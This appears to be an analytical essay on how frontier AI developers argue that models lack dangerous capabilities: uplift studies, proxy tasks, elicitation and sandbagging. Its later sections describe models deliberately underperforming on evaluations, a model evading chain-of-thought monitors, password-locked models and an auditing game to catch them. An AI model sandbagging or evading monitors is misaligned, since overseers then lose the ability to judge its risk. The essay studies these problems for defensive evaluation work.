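Results can also differ between kinds of weapon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied whether an Amazon model that had not yet been released helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They confirmed a material improvement only in the radiological plans. They would have missed it if they had studied only biological weapons and assumed the result applied to the other three.

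Gupta and colleagues also state the limits of their study, so a reviewer can see them and decide whether to accept them. Every scenario was an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties. The researchers assigned each participant a weapon and a target, and the participant planned the remaining steps, such as obtaining materials and evading the authorities. The plans did not have to include the attacker's escape, and the study excluded people with medium or high skill.

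Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will miss some routes to harm, so their inability argument requires only that the red team be "sufficiently competitive" with the attackers at finding them. To defend this premise, a developer first has to work out who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how strongly they want to cause a catastrophe. A team of specialists is plausibly better than amateurs at finding these routes. If the attacker is a nation state, the developer may be unable to tell whether its red team is competitive, because information about what such states can do is classified, as Barnett and Thiergart observe. Governments also keep some attack methods secret, which is why Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities.

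*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that developers give their red teams advantages that attackers lack, such as access to fine-tuning and to versions of the model without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart also think that a sophisticated attacker, such as a state, may find it easier to act directly than to spend months getting good work out of an AI system. But they expect this to change once a system exceeds human abilities or makes attacks much cheaper, so this argument is weakest for the most capable models.

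A red team can try to be as inventive as human attackers, but a misaligned model acting on its own may notice routes to harm that no person would. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that has also trained on genomic data and spots biological threats that humans miss. They think a developer may be able to justify its coverage of human misuse, but that justifying its coverage of threats from autonomous systems could be substantially harder.

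Clymer and colleagues propose testing how well the model plans, because a poor planner is unlikely to devise a strategy that the red team overlooked. This is reasonable for a weak model, but the developer's claim to have covered the routes to harm then depends on another proxy task, and somebody has to show that a model that fails the planning test really cannot plan.

### What failing a proxy task has to imply

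Barnett and Thiergart set a strict standard for proxy tasks, requiring that success at the proxy be necessary for success at the dangerous task. A proxy fails this standard if there is even one way to cause the harm without the ability it tests.

Goemans and colleagues define a proxy task more loosely, as one where performance correlates with the dangerous capability. Their template requires that an AI's failure on the test rule out the risk model, which is close to the strict standard. But they propose to support this with evidence that the tasks resemble steps of the attack or predict success at it, which can show a strong correlation without showing that the proxy is necessary.

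Suppose researchers test 200 AI systems to see which can solve a set of code-analysis puzzles and which can break into a company's network.

| | Can break in | Cannot break in |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the puzzles | 80 | 20 |
| Fails the puzzles | 4 | 96 |

A system that solves the puzzles has an 80% chance of being able to break in, and a system that fails them has a 4% chance. The puzzles are therefore a good proxy task by the looser standard. They don't meet the strict standard because four systems could not solve them but broke in anyway. Perhaps those systems called the help desk, pretended to be new employees and talked someone into giving them a password, which requires no code analysis.

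A developer whose model failed these puzzles could claim a 4% chance that it can break in, which is much weaker than claiming that it cannot. Even the 4% applies only to systems that resemble the 200. If the new model is unusually persuasive on the telephone, the true figure could be far higher, and the puzzle score would not reflect this. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe a similar gap in hiring, where a system can accurately predict how long employees will stay without measuring their diligence.

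The strict standard is the right one for a claim that a model cannot do something, but it is very hard to meet. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could meet it for misuse if they understand the routes to harm as well as the attackers do. They do not see how to meet it for autonomous systems, which might succeed without any of the tested skills. A developer can get closer by choosing steps that seem unavoidable, but an attacker may be able to pay somebody else to do even those. Most developers will have a correlation and some reasons to think that it extends to their model. Admitting this in the safety case and giving a probability seems more honest to me than claiming an implication.

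Goemans and colleagues warn that a developer under commercial pressure may also be tempted to choose tasks that its model does badly. They propose that outsiders check the choice of tasks.

### Pass marks and the people who set them

A proxy task also needs a pass mark, which in the cyber template is the score apprentices reach without the model. A developer can measure that score in an experiment or ask experts to estimate it.

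Goemans and colleagues worry that volunteers do not have the motives or practical constraints of real attackers. If the apprentices lose interest halfway through, they set the threshold too low, and the developer may treat a harmless model as dangerous. If the volunteers who use the model in an uplift study lose interest, the study understates what the model could do for someone determined. The second error is the bigger problem for a safety case.

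Researchers have tried to make up for participants' lack of an attacker's determination. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Gupta and colleagues gave theirs a persona with the attacker's life history and motives. The bonus and the persona are probably better than nothing, but they are weak substitutes for real determination.

The two teams also defined "novice" differently. Hong and colleagues accepted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. For biological attacks, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in microbiology or a related life science and excluded anyone who had completed a degree in the field, so a baseline from one group cannot simply serve as the threshold for the other.

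### Novices in a biology laboratory

The most direct test of whether AI models help novices with dangerous biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mainly undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to teach themselves skills that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

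The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They registered the design in advance, and the staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The group with models could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 became available partway through.

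The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a stand-in virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They knew the goal of each task but received no instructions for reaching it, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

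Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. Models seemed somewhat more useful on individual tasks. The group with models did better on four of the five, most notably in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

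To get a more sensitive estimate, the researchers later fitted a statistical model that pooled the tasks and allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access may therefore have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. The estimated probability that access helped at all was 85.5%.

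This interval would be cause for alarm if its lower end were above 1, but it is not. A safety case needs evidence that the effect is below some acceptable limit, so the important figure is the upper end, 2.62. Nobody has agreed on a limit to compare it with, and Hong and colleagues note the lack of consensus about how much help to a novice is meaningful.

The trial was also too small for the success rates observed. The researchers had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. At the observed rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

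### The same models on written tests

Models of the same period looked far more dangerous on written and computer-based tests. Righetti reports that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve in writing or at a computer, some with access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores.

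The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts. The study also had only 57 participants. Still, it found a much larger gain than the laboratory study did. The lowest plausible gain in the written study is about the same as the highest plausible gain on a typical laboratory task, though the two studies measured success differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

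Specialists had not expected such a gap. In a companion study to the laboratory trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the group with models would complete the core sequence, compared with 12% of the internet group. Goemans and colleagues had suggested that a developer could support its choice of proxy tasks by checking how well people forecast results in untested conditions. By that measure, experts were poor judges of how biology tests carry over to the laboratory, although in this case they overestimated the risk.

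The gap shows that a high score on a written test does not mean that a model can guide a novice through laboratory work. An inability argument depends on a model that fails the written test also being little help in the laboratory. That remains plausible, and the trial does not contradict it. Companies could once argue inability by pointing out that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, but Righetti writes that models now outperform experts on most of them. A developer who wants to argue inability in biology therefore needs evidence from harder and slower tests, such as the laboratory trial.

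### What the trial supports

A developer could cite the trial for the narrow claim that mid-2025 models did not make novices working alone for eight weeks in an equipped laboratory dramatically more likely to succeed. The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they also could not study the subject between sessions or ask other people for help, which made the trial harder.

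Participants may also have used the models poorly. Two in five of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, which also suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk, but a safety case has to account for an attacker who uses the model well.

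Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that many who failed at DNA assembly had a plan that could not have worked. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 27 used a wrong combination of DNA pieces and four more chose the wrong method. The other 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original figures had seemed to support a popular explanation for the lack of uplift, that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire only by doing something. In those figures, 56 of the 60 had requested the correct materials, yet only 12 completed the task. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, with the correct ones among them, and then used the wrong ones.

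The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41% probably overstates how well an average participant would have done with the right plan. But choosing the pieces is computer work, and the models often gave bad advice about it. This matters for an inability argument because a lack of manual skill might protect against several generations of models, while the next release can correct a mistake in the advice. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with poor prompts, and they think a new trial could find a larger effect.

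No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. According to Righetti, part of the reason for the delay is that the first trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes a trial roughly every six months, with quicker benchmarks for the models released in between. He limits this proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, for instance by tightening safeguards after a bad result.

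In the newer study by Gupta and colleagues, participants wrote plans but did no laboratory work. One group used the model from the start, another planned without it, and a third used it only to revise plans written without it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some model-assisted plans received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift in only one of the four domains. A developer that looked only at the quality of the plans would have drawn a more alarming conclusion than one that compared the groups.

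Developers are also trying to make the quicker tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI is concerned that benchmarks built from images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. The new tasks may be a better proxy for that work, but they test how well an agent interprets data, and a novice would still have to act on its advice in the lab.

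## Whether evaluators drew out the model's full ability

Even with good proxy tasks, an evaluation can understate a model's ability if the evaluators run the model badly. They may write a poor prompt, leave out a tool the model needs, or stop too early to find a method that works. Goemans and colleagues call this prosaic underelicitation, as opposed to sandbagging, in which the model underperforms on purpose.

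A developer can get a misleadingly low score without being dishonest, just by not preparing the model for the test. Developers mostly train their models to be helpful assistants, while a test of hacking or self-replication may involve hours of independent work. METR (2024) warns, in an example protocol for testing whether models can carry out harmful tasks on their own, that a model will do very poorly on such tests unless somebody prepares it for them.

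### The elicitation procedure

METR published its protocol in March 2024 with a set of tasks and guidelines for elicitation, and labelled the collection version 0.1. Goemans and colleagues drew on the guidelines for their cyber template. For example, evaluators might follow the guidelines to find out whether a model can break into a small web server.

Evaluators first need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. The raw model, before the developer trained it to follow instructions, wouldn't refuse, but it would fail because it is bad at working as an agent. The evaluators therefore want a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse them.

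Next they write a prompt that explains the goal and the available tools, perhaps with a worked example or advice to plan before acting. They give the model a command line and a web browser, and build scaffolding that lets it take many steps and keep notes. The scaffolding can also have the model propose several actions and pick the best. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work. The evaluators may also fine-tune the model on records of people doing similar tasks.

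Evaluators test each change to the prompt, scaffolding or training data on a development set of practice tasks, and keep the changes that help. They set the real test tasks aside, because tuning on those might produce an agent that was good only at the particular servers in them. METR would like the practice tasks to differ from the test tasks about as much as the test tasks differ from the real world, so that evaluators could see how well their improvements carry over to unfamiliar work.

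For the test itself, METR wants the agent to have a computing budget at least twice what a person would be paid to do the task. Evaluators should also repeat the runs if the result is close to a threshold, since METR found that the same agent with the same prompt can do well once and badly the next time.

Someone then reads the record of every run in which the agent did not get full marks. Suppose the agent found the flaw in the server, but its attack failed because the scaffolding cut off a long error message. This failure is spurious, and either the evaluators or an attacker could fix the scaffolding in an hour. If the agent saw the whole message and misunderstood it, the failure is more likely to be genuine.

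METR also asks evaluators to check the pattern of results. In one invented example, a model solves 70% of tasks that take a person several minutes and 20% of tasks that take 64 to 256 hours. A model that can sometimes do a month's work shouldn't fail so many tasks that take minutes, so METR would assume that the overall score is misleading.

Sorting failures into spurious and genuine takes a lot of labour and judgement. METR acknowledges in its overview of the guidelines that evaluators will overestimate the model if they wrongly excuse a failure, and underestimate it if they wrongly count one against it. Some weaknesses also don't show up as a particular mistake. For example, better prompting might improve the model's reasoning on every task, but evaluators wouldn't guess this from reading the failed runs.

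Evaluators also need a rule for when to stop trying to improve the model's results. METR's test is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve them. Goemans and colleagues would continue until no spurious failures remain and further work brings little improvement, and ideally until no known approach would predictably produce a large gain. Both rules cover only techniques that people already know or can foresee. METR considers a month of work without large gains moderately good evidence that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort, but it admits that a team may have missed an easy trick.

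AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. A developer therefore can't assume that the methods that worked on its last model will draw out the full ability of its new one.

### Fine-tuning as evidence of inability

Clymer and colleagues prefer supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, the main alternative, as a way to show that a model cannot do something. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on records of the evaluators' own work, so a model that still fails has failed even after studying many worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If no attempt succeeds, there is little to strengthen. Clymer and colleagues consider failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence because the model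 may simply never have come across a method that works.

Fine-tuning may also teach a model something it could not do before. This makes it harder to measure what the model could already do, but it matters less for an inability argument, as long as the attackers could fine-tune the model too.

Supervised fine-tuning can fail to reveal an ability for several reasons that involve no intent on the model's part:

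- The model might have succeeded by a method that the demonstrations don't contain. Human testers might click through a website page by page, for instance, when the model would do better by writing a script. Clymer and colleagues accept that failure after fine-tuning is strong evidence only about the strategies in the training data.
- The training itself may go wrong, so that the model never learns to imitate even the examples it has seen.
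- The evaluators may have too few demonstrations, or ones that are too similar, and the model then can't apply what it learned to a new task.
- An attacker may have better examples. Goemans and colleagues mention that a nation state could own a private database of software vulnerabilities and train the model on that.

More and better data would help with most of these problems, but someone has to be able to do a task to demonstrate it. This is manageable when evaluators are testing whether a model can match a cybersecurity apprentice. It becomes a serious limitation when the model might outperform the people making the demonstrations, and a failure by such a model is also the most important to check.

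### How much elicitation can change a result

Before these protocols existed, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure the effects of different techniques on one scale. Suppose a developer trains a model with computation C, and a new prompting method raises its benchmark score. Davidson and colleagues estimated C′, the training computation needed to reach the same higher score without the method. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much on that benchmark as training with five times the computation.

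"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviews published results for tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. Matching the improvement from most of these techniques would take more than five times as much training computation, and for many it would take more than twenty times as much. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about twenty times as much computation to train. The fine-tuning used roughly 0.1% of the computation originally used to train the small model.

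Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in the individual figures. A gain on one benchmark may also not extend to others. InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at that task and none on many other language tests. Developers have since built several of these techniques into their products, including tool use and reasoning before answering, so an evaluator who adds them today shouldn't expect gains as large as those in 2023.

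In a separate experiment, METR (2024) measured what its own elicitation added to OpenAI's. It ran agents based on GPT-4 on 195 tasks in areas such as programming, research and question answering. With METR's simplest scaffolding, the raw model solved 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 release about 30%, so OpenAI's later training made a very large difference. METR then added better tools and a second model that rated eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38%, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. Two publicly available agents that used the same model did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

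This gives some support to a developer's inability argument, since a competent team worked hard on a finished model and gained only eight points. But METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface, which offered fewer options than access to the weights would have. The tasks also weren't especially dangerous. OpenAI may already have trained GPT-4 for similar work, so there may be more room for improvement on tasks that no developer wants to optimise.

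### Two scores for one model

A much larger effect appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. On the day of the launch, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

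The difference came from the harness, the software around the model. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second harness used features OpenAI had designed for its models. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations to make room for more.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
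|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points lower with the standard harness and maximum reasoning effort than with the other harness and no reasoning effort, even though an evaluator who used the first setup would have seemed thorough. Spending more wouldn't have helped either, since the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

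About five weeks earlier, OpenAI had traced low scores for a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the same cause. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers read through the model's attempts and saw that it spent a long time on each move, made little progress and did not appear very bright. They then noticed that the harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to figure out each game again at every turn. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

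The researchers looked for a fault because the result puzzled them. The same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. People have less reason to question a low score on a test of weapons knowledge, because that result is welcome. Reading the transcripts might not reveal a fault, because a model that has lost its memory can look very much like one that lacks the ability.

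The difference between METR's eight points and ARC Prize's 37 may come from what the evaluators changed. METR added extra techniques to a model that already had most of what it needed. ARC Prize's standard harness withheld Astra's earlier reasoning, which OpenAI's models can normally use in both training and deployment. The first thing to check is therefore whether the model had everything its developer normally gives it. This won't always be enough, since Project Naptime got its large gain from GPT-4 Turbo with scaffolding that OpenAI had not supplied. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3, up from a score of 30.2%.

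ARC-AGI-3 is a useful illustration because its content is harmless, so an independent organisation could run the same model in both conditions and publish the scores, costs and settings. That would be harder with a test involving pathogens. The jump to 99.9% shows that a reader who knows only a model's name and score may be badly wrong about what the model can do. However, the games depend heavily on remembering earlier events, and ARC Prize itself points out that they have fixed rules and a narrow format. The result doesn't show that Astra can hack a company, or that a change of harness would raise its score on a hacking test by a similar amount. It also isn't evidence that OpenAI failed to draw out Astra's full ability in its own safety tests, where OpenAI could use all the features it had designed.

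Researchers at Stanford criticised OpenAI's handling of its scores as "benchmaxxing", or rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score goes up. The criticism is fair when scores are used to advertise a model. But evaluators should rerun evaluations this way when they are arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

### How much effort the attacker could make

How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker in the risk model. AISI points out that attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, the computing power they can afford, and their knowledge of the subject, which helps them write prompts and judge the answers.

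Davidson and colleagues' review cites an estimate of about $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4. In the review, fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01%, which for GPT-4 would be roughly $500,000 and $5,000. The data analyst in the cyber template, with $1,000 to spend, could afford neither. But asking a model to think step by step has no set-up cost, and the analyst could also download someone else's scaffolding. A nation state that may spend $10 million or more on one operation could pay for all of these methods.

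Which score a safety case should use also depends on the attacker's access to the model. TNW reports that after the Astra launch OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI doesn't sell. An argument about ordinary customers could perhaps use the lower score, but an argument about stolen weights should start from the higher one, because a thief can run the model at any setting.

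Even against ordinary users, evaluators need access that the users don't have, because they can't match the hours users will spend on the model. METR designed its protocol for a small team working for about a month with a few million dollars. After release, a very large number of people may try things with the model for a year, and only one of them has to find a better method. Barnett and Thiergart suggested giving evaluators fine-tuning and a model without safety training. Evaluators could also be given the model's full reasoning and settings that aren't on sale. If they still can't get the dangerous behaviour, there is reason to think that users with less access will fail too.

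Outside evaluators often have few of these advantages. In its GPT-4 experiment, METR could use the model only through OpenAI's interface. Even the developer's own team loses most of its advantage over a state that has stolen the weights, and the state may have better training data.

### What a failed test is worth

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the quality of elicitation matters. Suppose experts estimate before testing that a model has a 20% chance of having a certain dangerous ability. Suppose also that the test has no false positives, so a model without the ability always fails.

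If 20 of 100 such models have the ability and the elicitation reveals it 90% of the time, 18 of the 20 pass the test and 2 fail. The 80 models without the ability also fail, so 2 of the 82 that fail, or 2.4%, are dangerous. If the elicitation reveals the ability only half the time, 10 dangerous models fail along with the 80 harmless ones, so 10 of the 90 that fail, or 11%, are dangerous.

In general, if p is the probability before the test and d is the chance that the test reveals an ability the model really has, then

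P(ability | failed test) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

In the first case, the failed test reduces the risk to about an eighth of its starting value. In the second, the same result reduces it to a little over half. To bring the risk below 1% from the same starting point, the test would have to reveal the ability about 96% of the time.

The result also depends on how likely the model was to have the ability before the test. If experts put that chance at 50% because the model is so capable in general, and it then fails the test, the chance falls to 9% with the better elicitation and 33% with the worse. A developer that repeats last year's test on a stronger model and gets the same reassuring score therefore has a weaker argument than it did last year.

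Repeating a test provides less evidence than running a second, independent one. If each test would reveal the ability half the time, one failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 20% to about 11%, and a second failure on an independent test lowers it to about 6%. But if the model fails the first test because the scaffolding discards its reasoning, it will fail a repeat for the same reason, and the probability stays at 11%. A test by a second team that builds its own scaffolding therefore provides more evidence than a hundred extra runs with the old scaffolding.

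Nobody knows d, the probability that evaluators will find an ability the model has. They could estimate it by applying their whole procedure to models they already know have the ability and counting how often they find it. The estimate would apply to a new model only if that model hides its abilities in the same ways as the old ones. Without such an estimate, a developer who reports that a model failed the test hasn't shown whether the remaining risk is nearer to 2% or to 11%.

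### What a safety case has to document

A reviewer can't tell from a score alone whether a model is unable to do the task or was never prepared for it. METR raises this in response to the suggestion that evaluators keep their test tasks secret so that developers can't cheat. A developer that wants a low score can neglect elicitation without knowing the tasks. Secrecy would mainly help against a developer that deliberately trained its model to fail those particular tasks.

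Goemans and colleagues want developers to write a report on the elicitation process and submit it, with transcripts of individual runs, for independent review. They also suggest providing evidence that the evaluators followed outside guidelines, and auditing the company's quality management. The audits are weaker evidence, since a company can have excellent procedures and still miss a setting that triples the score.

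To be useful, the report would have to state which version of the model the evaluators tested, whether it had refusal training, what the scaffolding allowed it to remember, and how much computation it could use. It should also give the score after each round of improvement, so that a reviewer can see if the score was still rising when the team stopped, which would mean they stopped too early. AISI has its researchers report both the techniques that worked and those that didn't, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the failed ones. In a safety case, a list of failed techniques would be some of the best evidence that the evaluators had really searched for ones that work.

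Someone also has to check that the developer made a real effort to draw out the model's full ability. METR gives three options: outside evaluators do all the elicitation, outside evaluators examine the developer's report, or the developer states publicly that it tried its best and the public relies on whistleblowers to contradict it if that is false. The last option takes by far the least work and would probably persuade only people who already trusted the developer.

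Developers have disclosed some of this, but unevenly. OpenAI did tell readers that ARC had not fine-tuned GPT-4, but they can't calculate d from the 0% replication score in its GPT-4o system card. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked up an internal benchmark in Astra's system card and found "barely any details about the evaluation" and no count of the test items, TNW reports. That benchmark measures how often the model makes things up, so their finding doesn't show how well OpenAI documents its tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's disclosure still compares poorly with that of ARC Prize, which published the score and cost for a set of puzzle games at every level of reasoning effort on both harnesses, and made its testing code public.

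## Whether the model was trying during the test

Evaluators can do everything right and still get a misleading score because of what the model does during the test. Suppose a model has to break into a small server and find a secret string. It might find a way in but report that there isn't one, which is called sandbagging. It might cheat by looking up a published solution and submitting the string. Or it might notice from the server's tidy, artificial layout that this is a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It doesn't change the score by itself, since a model that recognises a test can still do its best.

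Sandbagging makes a dangerous model look safe. Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, but it can also lower a score if the evaluators mark every cheating run as a failure. Awareness of being tested matters mainly because a model that can tell a test from real work could behave differently during the test.

### Whether models are able to sandbag

In their cyber template of November 2024, Goemans and colleagues included a separate claim about sandbagging but discussed it only briefly. They judged that the frontier models of the day were "very unlikely to be capable of such deceptive behaviour". They also considered sandbagging less relevant to a safety case that deals only with misuse, presumably because a model with its own motives for hiding an ability would also hide it from criminals.

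That reasoning covers only one cause of sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer could also cause it by accident. For instance, training that removes only a model's open refusals might leave it quietly doing dangerous tasks badly. Anthropic's 2026 risk report allows that people could also cause sandbagging deliberately, by instructing a model to underperform on dangerous capability tests, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. In both cases, the model may still have the ability, and an attacker could use it.

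It is no longer reasonable to call a frontier model very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company pushed the model to evade monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra was able to underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing. OpenAI stresses that it obtained this result mostly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and that in its other tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't show that Astra has ever sandbagged unprompted.

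Models can also underperform without any special training. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that cues in the prompt about what would follow from a good score lowered performance. The exception was programming, where models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to do badly but still produced correct code. This is mildly good news for tests of hacking, which involve a lot of code, though this exception may not last.

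### Abilities behind a password

Evaluators rarely know which of a model's abilities are hidden, so they can't tell whether they have found them all. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding abilities deliberately. They trained models to perform well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. The score with the password showed what each model could do. The researchers then tried to reach that score without the password, mostly by fine-tuning.

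The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. For long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because the model can learn so little from a one-letter answer. Demonstrations on one kind of problem also unlocked performance on other kinds, and even abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password.

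These results supported the cyber template's main defence against sandbagging, the claim that a model could not hide an ability from evaluators who fine-tuned it. But training did not always recover the full ability. When the demonstrations came from a mediocre model, the locked model outperformed that model but stayed short of its own full ability, however many examples it was trained on. The models' explanations of faulty code also never scored as well as they did with the password, probably because the models could not imitate the demonstrations well. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance only if the model's first attempts were good enough.

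Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning was effective for 2024 models but might be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceeded those of the human demonstrators. Their locked models were also small, with about seven billion parameters.

### Looking for sandbaggers blind

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked, but an evaluator with a new model doesn't know whether it is holding back. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran an exercise to see how much difference that makes. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The two sandbagging models were versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated a much smaller one unless a password was present. One, Cedar, underperformed on many tests, while the other, Oak, did so only on capture-the-flag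 hacking challenges, the kind of task on which the cyber template relies. The other three models were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to attract suspicion.

The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing. It estimated a greater than 90% chance that each harmless model was sandbagging, and wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar."

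Mahran's theorem applies only if the imitation is exact. Cedar's imitation of the smaller model wasn't exact, but it was good enough to fool three or four specialists. Probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception inside a model, flagged Cedar. They also flagged harmless models, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the results.

In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Cedar's scores rose sharply after training on one correct demonstration, and the team caught it. The team also cleared one of the harmless models, but lost confidence in its earlier, correct verdict on Oak because it ran out of time before training any model on the hacking challenges. It finished with two correct verdicts out of five. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on a hacking demonstration would probably have exposed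 Oak.

One demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training on other tests or against refusals did not. This is less encouraging than the 2024 result, where demonstrations for one kind of problem also unlocked performance on other kinds. A developer who cites a model's failure on a hacking test should therefore have fine-tuned the model on hacking, not just on something easier to demonstrate.

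Harmless models sometimes improved after training too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. A developer making an inability argument can report the higher score either way. Detecting sandbagging still matters, because a model that sandbagged on one test gives a reviewer reason to doubt its results on every other test.

The exercise had one blue team and ten models, counting a trial round, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms because of its own goals. On the other hand, a real sandbagger's chain of thought might reveal its plan, while these models could underperform without planning to.

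The blue team took its demonstrations from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than any of the five. A developer testing the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to use and must get demonstrations from human experts.

### Recognising a test

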